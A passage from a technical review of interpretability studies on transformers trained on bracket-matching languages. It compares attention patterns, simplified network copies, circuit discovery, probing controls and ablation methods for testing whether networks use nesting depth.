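If s is not zero, this approaches s/‖s‖ as β grows, and the information about the first bracket disappears. The feed-forward network that comes next is continuous, so its predictions for the two strings also become the same. But one string needs `)` and the other needs `]`. A network that is right at every length must therefore have s = 0, and the same argument covers pairs of every type and depth:

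u(opening bracket) + u(its closing bracket) = 0

This is the *balance condition*. For the two vectors to cancel, the values must point in opposite directions, and the bracket with the longer value must get proportionally less attention. If an opening bracket gets twice as much attention as its partner, its value must be half as long. The values don't change with the query, so this 2-to-1 attention ratio must hold whichever closing bracket comes last. The difference in attention scores, q · k_open − q · k_close, must therefore be the same for every such query.

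Wen and colleagues also prove a converse. If the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the feed-forward network is large enough, attention that meets the condition can support perfect prediction at every length. The condition does not specify which brackets should get the most attention.

### Uniform attention is enough

Equal attention to every bracket meets the balance condition, because the two scores in a pair never differ. To see how it can work, give each combination of type and depth its own direction in the vector space. An opening bracket contributes +1 in its direction, and its partner contributes −1 in the same direction. For the string `[](()`, this gives:

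| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `[` | `]` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution | +square₁ | −square₁ | +round₁ | +round₂ | −round₂ |

The contributions add up to round₁, which represents the one bracket still open. The feed-forward network can use this to determine that the next closing bracket must be round. The sum of the values encodes the whole stack, which isn't visible in the attention map because all the weights are equal.

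The first layer can use uniform attention too. It averages +1s and −1s, as in the bracket checker described earlier, and the start marker supplies a value that shrinks at the same rate as the string grows. Dividing the average by this value gives the depth at any length. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, it reached more than 99% accuracy, so training can find such a solution.

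A minimal first layer is a strong assumption, but it doesn't undermine the claim that many solutions exist, because a first layer that passes on more information only adds solutions. However, finding the *most recent* bracket at a given depth requires positional information, which a minimal first layer discards. The strings `()[()` and `[](()` both end in a round closing bracket at depth 1, so the final query is the same. In the first string, a stack-like head must attend more to the square bracket at depth 1 than to the round one, and in the second it must do the opposite. It can't do both with the same query and the same keys. Therefore, only experiments with ordinary first layers can show whether training tends to produce the stack-like pattern.

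### Networks that are nearly perfect

The exact condition applies to networks that are perfect at every length. For nearly perfect networks on strings of length N, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version:

‖u(opening bracket) + u(its closing bracket)‖ ≤ (C/N) · P

P is the size of the head's output after a short string of mostly unclosed brackets, and C does not depend on N. A string of length N can contain almost N/2 completed pairs. If each pair leaves a small residue, their sum must not obscure the bracket that is still open.

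The proof requires an average error small enough to ensure correct output on even the rarest string. In the simplest case, with two bracket types and an even chance of opening or closing, the squared error on strings of 40 brackets would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁸. Training does not come close to that, so the theorem gives a reason to expect approximate balance in trained networks but does not guarantee it.

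A second theorem shows that a transformer with random weights can, with high probability, be pruned to closely approximate any given transformer that is somewhat narrower and has a quarter as many layers. Pruning here means setting individual weights to zero. Half the layers in this construction only pass their input along, and these layers can be anywhere. For any one weight matrix in the random network, there are therefore two pruned networks that share the matrix exactly but compute different functions, so inspecting that matrix alone could not tell them apart.

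This result, too, is about which networks can exist, and people do not normally build networks by pruning random ones. But it shows why Ahuja and colleagues were right to also try their subnetwork search on random weights. In a large enough random network, a search that can remove individual weights could find a subnetwork that computes almost any function, although their search could remove only whole heads.

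### The patterns that training produces

Wen and colleagues tested whether training tends to produce the stack-like pattern rather than the alternatives. They trained transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy on in-distribution (ID) strings, but their second-layer attention typically did not look like a stack. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had different attention patterns, and adding position information also changed the patterns.

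To measure these differences, they compared networks from 40 random initialisations on a string of 16 brackets, adding up the squared differences between each pair of attention maps. The average was 2.20 for networks with position encoding and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. This score measures how much the networks' maps differ from each other, not how far they are from a stack-like pattern, so the evidence that stack-like patterns are atypical comes from examples of the maps.

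In further experiments with two- and three-layer networks, the average difference between attention maps was at most 0.23 in the first layer, against 3.33 for random maps, but always above 5 in the second. Differences that large can arise when networks concentrate their attention on different positions. In the three-layer networks, first-layer attention was close to uniform, as one would expect if they compute depth by averaging. The networks may therefore find the depth in the same way but use it differently.

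A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets and another to brackets of particular types, but neither pattern is related to copying. The network can copy each bracket without attention because the vector at each position already encodes that bracket.

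However, the second-layer heads that Friedman and colleagues examined did show a stack-like pattern, putting the most attention on the most recent unclosed bracket. The number of bracket types may explain the difference between the two studies. The uniform design above needs a direction for each combination of type and depth. Wen and colleagues' strings had 8 combinations, and their networks had 50-dimensional vectors. Friedman and colleagues used 20 types and a maximum depth of 10, which gives 200 combinations, but their vectors had only 32 dimensions. A head that singles out one bracket needs far fewer dimensions. Neither study tests this explanation.

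Bracket-matching heads also appear outside such small experiments. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a circuit that recognises nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language, but leaves open whether the circuit resembles the algorithms people have written by hand.

### Training for balance

Networks that Wen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, than on short strings. Imperfect balance could explain this, along with attention dilution. Suppose each completed pair leaves a residue 1% as large as the open bracket's contribution, always in the same direction. The residues from 10 pairs then add up to 10% of that contribution, while those from 225 pairs add up to 225%.

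Among networks with a minimal first layer, those with larger residues did worse on long strings. Wen and colleagues then put a few nested pairs, such as `(())`, in front of a training string and added a penalty to the training objective if the network's predictions for the rest of the string changed. The penalty reduced the residues and improved accuracy on long strings.

The result agrees with the theory, but the penalty directly trains the network to ignore completed pairs, which is much of what the long strings test, so the improvement alone does not show that more balanced attention caused it. In a second set of experiments, where strings could end with brackets still open, the penalty still helped, but the size of the residues no longer predicted accuracy on long strings.

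### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers usually reduce a network's internal vectors to something they can plot or describe, and then explain the reduced version. Friedman and colleagues tested this practice by running the network with the reduced version put back into it.

They trained three networks on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10). A string's *structure* is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types. The test sets, of 20,000 strings each, fall into these groups:

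- *seen structure*: new strings with structures that occurred in training
- *unseen structure*: strings with new structures but no greater depth, in one set of up to 32 tokens and another of longer strings
- *unseen depth*: strings nested more deeply than any in training

The test covered only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The networks soon became perfect on seen structures and later became almost perfect on unseen ones. Murty and colleagues had found the same delay on this task. On strings with unseen depth, the networks scored about 75%.

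Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged.

- *Fewer dimensions.* They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and kept only the parts of the keys and queries that lie along the top few directions.
- *Clustering.* They sorted the keys and queries into groups of similar vectors and replaced each vector with the centre of its group.
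- *One-hot attention.* They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

Friedman and colleagues fitted the first two methods to keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data. The table compares two of the copies with the original.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Copy with four dimensions | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | 100% | Almost always makes the same prediction | Close match |
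| Unseen structure | Nearly 100% | Often differs from the original | Close match |
| Unseen depth | About 75% | Often differs from the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering, like using fewer dimensions, produced copies that matched the original well on seen structures and less well on others. Someone who tested the four-dimensional copy only on seen structures would conclude that four of the 32 dimensions contain everything the head needs. Using that copy, they would then expect the original to fail on new structures that it handles well.

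Friedman and colleagues use strings with seen structures as their in-distribution test, but these strings are unusually short, with none longer than 30 tokens. Long random strings almost never repeat a structure from training, because even 15 pairs of brackets can be nested in about 9.7 million ways. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, nearly all had unseen structures, and the results were almost identical to those for the longer unseen structures. These fresh strings are in distribution by the usual definition. The four-dimensional copy therefore matches the original on short strings with familiar structures but not on ordinary held-out data, so an ordinary held-out test would have exposed its failure on new structures. The strings with unseen depth are out-of-distribution (OOD) by either definition.

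### What the copies lose

The errors suggest what the discarded dimensions contain. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones. This helps because the bracket the head has to find is always an even number of positions back. In `([][]`, for example, the last position is the fifth and the target is the first.

When a simplified copy attends to the wrong position, it usually misses by an even number of positions. It still separates odd depths from even ones but no longer clearly separates, say, depth 3 from depth 5. A short, shallow string may have no bracket at depth 5 to confuse with one at depth 3, so the copy is good enough there. The original network also makes errors of this kind, and an eight-dimensional copy reproduces many of them. But that copy fails on many strings at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeds.

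Friedman and colleagues found that the original network places the vectors for new depths roughly where one would expect from the shallower ones, but closer together. The network may use extra directions to tell them apart. A simplification method fitted only to shallow strings would drop those directions because the vectors for shallow strings hardly vary along them. Including deeper strings might reduce the gap between the simplified copy and the original, but this requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs the network will meet. Even then, a direction that matters for a rare input can account for too little variation to be kept.

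One-hot attention fails in the opposite way. On deep strings, the original network often gives the correct bracket the highest score but spreads so much attention over other positions that it produces a wrong answer. The one-hot copy attends only to the highest-scoring position, so it gets some of these cases right. Describing the head as attending to the top of the stack would therefore be accurate for the copy but would overstate what the original network can do.

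### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on four-layer transformers with four heads per layer, trained to predict the next character in Java functions with a maximum nesting depth of 3. The test sets contained new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Friedman and colleagues reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and looked at characters that the original model predicted correctly.

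The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages, with no visible gap on deeper Java functions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text helps predict the type of a closing bracket, so the network depends less on precise attention than with random brackets.

The gaps were larger for closing brackets and repeated names, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which a network can often predict from nearby text. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. This head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what followed it. A researcher relying on the simplified version would underestimate how well this copying carries over to new languages.

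In the SCAN task, networks turn commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The gap was small on longer sequences and absent when the networks had to combine a familiar verb with other words in new ways. The networks in the second test may have represented that verb much like the others, in which case a simplification fitted to the training data would already cover it.

### Explanations checked only on familiar data

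An explanation of a network usually leaves something out, and a test on familiar data shows only that the missing part does not matter on that data. The simplified copies make this problem measurable. *Position* warns that explanations tested on the data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing them on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail.

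The problem is more serious when researchers want to rule out a mechanism. Barez and colleagues discuss methods that replace parts of a language model with a more readable substitute and then search the substitute for mechanisms such as deception. They point out that if the search finds nothing, the conclusion applies only to the substitute. Friedman and colleagues' one-hot copy is a small example of this risk, since it lacks some of the original network's failures.

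Partial evidence can still be useful. Li and colleagues used hierarchical heads to predict behaviour, which requires only a reliable correlation across networks. But explaining a single network requires accounting for what its other parts do with a hierarchical head's output.

### Following the whole computation

Wen and colleagues object to inferring a function from a single component. They say their results do not contradict research that traces a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The bracket design that uses uniform attention is easy to understand once one also knows the values and what the feed-forward network does with their sum, even though the attention pattern looks uninformative by itself. Friedman and colleagues also simplified one component at a time, although they expected that simplifying a whole circuit might increase the gaps.

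Later work gives this reply some support. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. In one task, the network must close a list with either `]` or `]]`. A head in an early layer spreads its attention almost evenly and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the network writes `]]` if the average exceeds it.

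Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from these steps. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the network write `]]`. A very long nested list should lower the average and make it write `]`. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. The first head's attention map would not have suggested either failure, because nearly uniform attention is compatible with many computations.

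This is good evidence that a traced circuit can predict behaviour on new inputs, but the circuit only has to tell flat lists from nested ones. Explaining each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability.

Researchers usually find circuits in larger models with automated methods, and these circuits can have the same weakness as Friedman and colleagues' copies. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits for different versions of the same task in three pretrained models and tested whether a circuit found on one version could account for the model's behaviour on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

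In one of these tasks, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what a particular box contains. In one model, a circuit found using questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The model may use different mechanisms for different positions, or it may use a shared mechanism and the method missed the parts that matter little for the first object.

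The scores used to choose between circuits can also be misleading. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network, for example with signals from another prompt, and checking how closely the outputs match the full network's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found in pretrained models by four automated methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

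Some disagreement is expected, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get a few close decisions wrong. But the replacement signals also contribute, since they give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favoring the better circuit in 96. Their own measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so even a circuit that does well on it may work differently inside the intact network.

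## Whether a network uses the nesting depth that a probe can read

Hand-written transformer designs for bracket tasks usually compute the nesting depth and then use it, for example to find the bracket that has to close next. A trained network may not work this way, even if a probe can read the depth from its vectors. The depth might be a by-product of some other computation, or the network might have used it in an earlier layer and no longer use it in the layer being probed.

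Four recent studies read the nesting depth from networks trained on brackets. One makes no claim about whether the networks use this depth, one concludes that they depend on it, another that they hardly use it, and the last that the usual test can't give an answer. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each network had to output and where the experimenters intervened.

### Reading the depth

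Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on Dyck-1 and on "shuffles" of it. Shuffle-k interleaves k properly nested strings, each with its own type of bracket. The string `([)]` is in Shuffle-2, though not in Dyck-2, because each type of bracket is properly nested if one ignores the other. Checking a shuffled string requires tracking the current depth of each type, but not the order in which the brackets were opened. A set of counters is enough for this, which is why these are called *counter languages*.

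After each symbol, the network had to output the set of all symbols that could come next. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each bracket type to read its nesting depth from the layer's output vectors. Even linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of a vector's entries, had high accuracy.

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's *selectivity*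 as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can learn meaningless labels almost as well.

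*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) lists selectivities for Tiwari and colleagues' linear probes of 48.8 points on Dyck-1 and 85.8 for one of the bracket types in Shuffle-6. These selectivities are high, but the control was weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. It randomised the depths without tying them to anything a probe could recognise, so no probe could have predicted them on new strings, however much it could memorise.

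The figures also depend on how common each depth is. A selectivity of 85.8 means the control probe scored at most 14.2%, probably less than always guessing the most common depth would score. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used a stricter control for depth, swapping depth labels between whole strings. The control probes scored about 24%, even with 11 possible depths, because some depths are more common than others at a given position. The real probes reached 100%, so depth was clearly readable in those networks.

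As a further check, Tiwari and colleagues compiled a hand-written program for Dyck-1 into transformer weights, and their probes found the depth there too. This shows that the method can detect the depth when a known algorithm produces it, but not what a positive result means in a network whose algorithm is unknown. As Jiang points out, a linear probe can read the depth from any vectors that contain the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. An attention head that averages +1s and −1s supplies such information at every position, whether or not a later layer uses it. A probe could therefore read the depth even in a network that follows the equal-count rule.

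Tiwari and colleagues state explicitly that they make no claim about whether the networks' outputs depend on these representations.

### Removing one direction

Singh took up that question with the same type of network. The first step is to train a linear probe for the depth of one bracket type. Singular value decomposition then gives the single direction w, of length 1, to which the probe is most sensitive. The ablation subtracts the part of each vector h that lies along this direction:

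h′ = h − α(w · h)w

At α = 1, the resulting vector has no component along w. Singh applied this operation to the vectors leaving the transformer's only layer and passed the results to the decoder, the linear layer that produces the output. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is "causally necessary for model performance".

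The measure counts a string as correct only if the network gets every position right, so it makes the damage look larger than it is at any one position. If a network is right at 90% of positions and its errors are independent, it gets only about 4% of 30-symbol strings entirely right. Accuracy by position fell much less than accuracy on whole strings.

The task also makes a large effect likely. In a shuffled string, an opening bracket can always come next, and a closing bracket can come next exactly when the depth of its type is above zero. To produce the correct output, the final vector therefore has to encode whether each depth is above zero in a form that one linear layer can read. A probe trained on the same vectors to read the depth is likely to find a similar direction. Removing that direction just before the decoder then removes the decoder's main input.

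This is good evidence that the decoder reads the direction the probe found. Singh also takes the collapse as a sign that no alternative encoding compensates for the loss, but the decoder's weights are fixed, so it could not have switched to another copy of the information even if the vector contained one. Because the ablation comes after all the transformer's internal steps, the experiment also does not show how the transformer computes the depth or what it would do if it lost the depth earlier.

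### Masking one attention edge

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found almost the opposite for depth. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to predict the next bracket in strings from Dyck-(20, 10) and four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18. Like Friedman and colleagues, they scored only closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

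In the basic network, the correlation between the true nesting depth and a linear probe's estimate was 0.67 on in-distribution strings, but only 0.38 on deeper strings and 0.18 on longer ones. Removing the probe's direction from the final vectors of the networks trained on the harder languages did not lower their accuracy.

The result was similar for the *tree distance* between two brackets, the number of steps between them in the tree formed by the nested pairs. Removing the eight directions most closely aligned with the distance probe lowered accuracy by 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. The output evidently depended more on other parts of the vector than on the part the probe had found.

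Attention mattered far more. When these networks choose a closing bracket, the second-layer head puts about 98% of its attention on the top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues *masked* this connection, or edge, by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which reduces its weight to zero and increases the other weights so that they still sum to one. This lowered accuracy on the harder languages by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for masking a random edge.

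The comparison with a random edge rules out that masking just any edge breaks the network. But it is a weak control, because a random edge usually carries very little attention and removing it changes little. Masking the main edge also creates an unnatural state, since the head then spreads all its attention over brackets that together normally receive about 2% of it. Even so, accuracy could hardly have fallen this far if the matching bracket's type had also reached the output by another route.

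These networks have stack-like attention, which was not typical of Wen and colleagues' networks. The difference may again come from the number of bracket types, which here is 20 to 40, with vectors of at most 64 dimensions.

To find where the bracket's type arrives, Sharma and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies internal vectors from one run of a network into another. Suppose the network reads `([]` and correctly predicts `)`. Changing the first bracket to `{` makes it predict `}`. One can then run the network on the changed string but replace the vector at the last position, at a chosen stage, with the vector from the original run. If the prediction returns to `)`, the copied vector was enough to restore it.

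Patching the vector at the prediction position restored none of the original answers when done before the second layer's attention and all of them when done after it. Sharma and colleagues note that the full recovery was inevitable, because every step after that attention depends only on the restored vector. The earlier failure is informative because it shows that the vector could not yet determine the type, so the second layer's head had to bring that information from another position.

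An experiment in an appendix tests how the second layer's head finds the right bracket, and its result complicates the main one. Sharma and colleagues removed directions aligned with their probes from the head's queries and keys. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Keeping only those directions was also harmful, so the head depends on them and on something else.

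One would expect this if the head works roughly like Yao and colleagues' design, which finds the bracket by comparing depths. Depth would then be essential for finding the bracket, but not for choosing the type afterwards. Sharma and colleagues say that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry their probes found, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the model encodes depth "but does not use it for prediction".

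The evidence from the appendix is weaker than the evidence from masking. The appendix compares removing directions from the queries and keys with removing them from the final vectors, where no attention is left to disturb. It does not compare this with removing random directions from the queries and keys, and removing any 32 of the 64 dimensions might disrupt the attention head. The depth probe also has only one direction, so sets of 8 or more presumably come from the distance probe. Tree distance depends on depth, but the result does not isolate the effect of depth.

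The mechanism can also be in different layers in different networks. Another network with the same settings did its retrieval in the first layer. In a companion experiment on matching verbs to their subjects, masking the edge from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when Sharma and colleagues masked the edge in both layers.

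### What a removed direction leaves behind

Singh, and Sharma and colleagues, both removed a probe's direction and measured the damage, but they drew opposite conclusions. Jiang argues that this test can't support either conclusion unless removing the direction makes the quantity unreadable, which it usually doesn't.

Suppose that a network stores a number y, either 0 or 1, twice:

h = (y, y)

A probe that uses the first coordinate reads y perfectly, and its direction is w = (1, 0). Removing this direction gives

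h′ = h − (w · h)w = (0, y)

The old probe now receives zero every time, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y from the second coordinate without error. If the later layers use the first coordinate, the network's accuracy collapses even though h′ still contains y. If they use the second, its accuracy is unchanged even though the network depends on y. Neither result shows what would happen if y were removed.

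The result in this example depends on the probe's direction. If the probe weighted both coordinates equally, its direction would be (1, 1)/√2, and removing it would leave (0, 0). Removing one direction can therefore be enough, and training a new probe on the altered vectors tests whether it was. Jiang calls for this *refit check* before anyone interprets an ablation.

Jiang tested four-layer networks of five architectures, including transformers, LSTMs and two versions of Mamba, a recent alternative to transformers. The networks were trained on three tasks, one of which was to output the nesting depth in Dyck-2 strings, which contain two types of bracket. In the transformers trained on brackets, a probe could read the depth with 100% accuracy after the first layer. After Jiang removed the direction that the probe used, a refitted probe was still 100% accurate, but the networks' own accuracy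 dropped by almost a third. Across all tasks and architectures, accuracy after removing one direction stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 networks.

Neither Singh nor Sharma and colleagues refitted a probe, but one of Sharma and colleagues' results shows the problem anyway. A probe read the type of the bracket at the top of the stack from their final vectors with 100% accuracy. Removing that probe's direction did far less damage than masking the attention edge, and they took this as a sign that the information matters in the attention pattern and not in the vectors. But the output layer receives only the final vector, so it must get the bracket type from there. The small effect more likely means that most of the information survived the removal, as one would expect when a single direction has to distinguish 20 or more types.

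### Removing everything a linear probe can read

If one direction is not enough, one can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* for this purpose:

1. Train a linear classifier W to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of W, the set of all x for which Wx = 0. This deletes everything the classifier was using.
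3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than guessing.

If h = (y, y) and the probe uses one coordinate at a time, this takes two rounds. The first changes h to (0, y), and the second changes it to (0, 0).

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

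Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, adapted the method to test whether a model uses the properties that a probe can read. They erased grammatical properties from the final vectors of BERT, an early transformer language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

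| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could read the ends of phrases well, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing part of speech did much more harm than erasing random directions. The last row is hard to interpret because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 of them would do severe harm.

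Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They hid the word that BERT had to predict and erased information about where phrases end from one layer at a time. Erasing it from the sixth layer harmed BERT's predictions the most. Erasing a property from an early layer may have no effect even if the network uses that property, because later layers sometimes rebuild it.

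Jiang applied this test to the networks that output depth, erasing directions at the first layer where a probe could read the depth well and letting the remaining layers run. The loss is measured relative to chance:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

In the transformers, removing 32 of 128 directions caused a relative loss of 0.83, against 0.04 for 32 random directions. For a network that starts at 100%, with chance at one in eleven, a loss of 0.83 means accuracy falls to about 25%. The two kinds of Mamba network had losses of 0.56 and 0.67, against at most 0.03 for random directions. The evidence is weaker for the recurrent networks, because removing random directions caused losses of 0.28 in the LSTMs and 0.14 in the GRUs.

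The bracket test is incomplete by Jiang's own standard, however, because the erasure never made the depth unreadable in any bracket network. Even after Jiang removed 100 directions, the limit he had set, a fresh probe on the transformers scored 31%, well above the chance level of 9%. Removing 100 random directions also caused a relative loss of 0.59, so the comparison uses 32 directions. The result shows that the later layers depend heavily on those 32 directions, but some depth remained readable, as it did in the (y, y) example.

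Erasure was more complete on parity, where the network has to output whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the Mamba-2 networks, it lowered the probe's accuracy to 52%, where guessing gives 50%, and caused a relative loss of 0.97. Removing the same number of random directions caused no loss. After 23 directions were removed from one Mamba network, a new probe was almost at chance, but the network still solved the task. This is the only case in Jiang's main experiments where a completed erasure did no damage, and a nonlinear form of the information may have survived it.

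Performance can also drop because the erasure removes more than depth. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can rely on features that merely correlate with its target, even in a setting designed to prevent this. Erasing the probe's directions then erases those features too. In bracket strings, depth correlates with position and with whether the last bracket was an opening one. Removing random directions as a comparison controls for the number of dimensions removed but not for these correlations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that iterative projection also makes random changes to the vectors, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove the target more selectively.

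The number of removed directions also doesn't measure how many dimensions the network uses for depth. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a case where the same information takes one removal or two, depending on the coordinates. Let S and N be unrelated random numbers, and let the probe predict whether S is positive. If the vector is (S, N), removing the first coordinate leaves only N, which doesn't help the probe. If the same information is stored as (S + N, N), the probe can recover S by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the combination S + 2N, which still helps to predict whether S is positive, so a second removal is needed.

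### Why the results differ

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that counts | Every symbol that can come next | Type of the closing bracket | Nesting depth |
| Place of removal | Final vectors | Final vectors | An earlier layer, with the later ones re-run |
| Directions removed for depth | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Result | Almost every string contains an error | No loss | Relative loss of 0.83 in transformers |

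Singh's results are the opposite of Sharma and colleagues', most likely because the tasks differ. Both studies removed a single direction from the final vectors, so neither the place nor the size of the removal explains the difference. Singh's decoder has to determine whether each depth is above zero. The output layer in Sharma and colleagues' networks has to choose the correct bracket type from at least 20, and a depth of 3, for example, doesn't indicate which type is correct.

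Depth still matters for their networks' other predictions. A closing bracket cannot come next at depth zero, nor can an opening bracket at the maximum depth. But their accuracy measure covers only the type of closing brackets, so it would not show damage to the network's ability to predict whether a bracket can open or close.

Jiang's task requires the nesting depth most directly, because the depth is the answer. A network that answers correctly must represent the depth in some form by the last layer. The erasure experiment can therefore measure only how much the later layers depend on the directions in which a probe finds the depth, not whether the network uses depth at all.

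Another of Jiang's experiments shows that the training task strongly affects what a network represents. Jiang trained four-layer transformers on the same Dyck-2 strings, some to output the depth and others the type of the bracket at the top of the stack. The test strings were grouped into sets in which neither counts nor the last few symbols could be used to predict the type. After the third layer, a probe read the type with 96% accuracy in the networks trained to output it, but with only 54% in those trained to output depth, where guessing gives 50%. Jiang did not find this difference in two much larger pretrained models when comparing them at equal accuracy on the task.

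Where the depth is removed also matters, because an attention head can use it only before or during its search. Removing it from the final vectors can't affect a search that has already happened, so Sharma and colleagues' finding of no effect there is compatible with the large effect of removing it from queries and keys. Results can differ even between neighbouring layers, as in Jiang's Mamba networks, where removing one direction after the third layer caused a relative loss of 0.12 to 0.14 and removing one after the fourth caused none, although probes were equally accurate at both. Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model that counts objects in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They found that patching object vectors changed the count in the middle layers, where probes read it poorly, but not in the final layers, where probes read it well.

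The size of the removed subspace explains much of the contrast within Jiang's results. On parity and a related task, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 5%, while erasing the whole subspace caused relative losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Size explains Sharma and colleagues' null result less convincingly. When they removed 16 directions for tree distance, accuracy fell by 0.32, but it fell by 0.63 when they removed 16 random directions. They did not run the same series of removals for depth.

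### What can still be claimed

In most of Sharma and colleagues' networks, the type of the closing bracket depends on the second layer's attention to the top of the stack. Masking and patching both support this. It is the best-supported claim in these bracket studies about what a network uses, and it does not depend on a probe for depth. The claim applies only to those networks, because others with the same architecture and training can do this in another layer.

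Singh's claim holds in a narrower form, that the decoder relies on the direction found by the probe. No experiment is needed to show that the network uses some information about depth, because any network must distinguish zero from positive depths to identify the permitted closing brackets. This does not imply that the network maintains anything like a stack, since counters are enough for these languages. The ablation also does not show how the network computes the counts.

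Jiang's erasure experiment supports a similar claim about the bracket transformers, that their later layers depend on a set of directions that encode nesting depth. This claim is less well supported than the general warning about removing a single direction. A probe can usually still read the quantity after one direction is removed, so neither a collapse in performance nor a null result shows whether the network needs that quantity.

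Sharma and colleagues' evidence shows only that the output layer can choose the type of a closing bracket without the one direction they removed. It does not show that the network makes no use of depth. They measured this on in-distribution strings, and Li and colleagues' ablations showed that the effects of an ablation can be quite different on unfamiliar strings.

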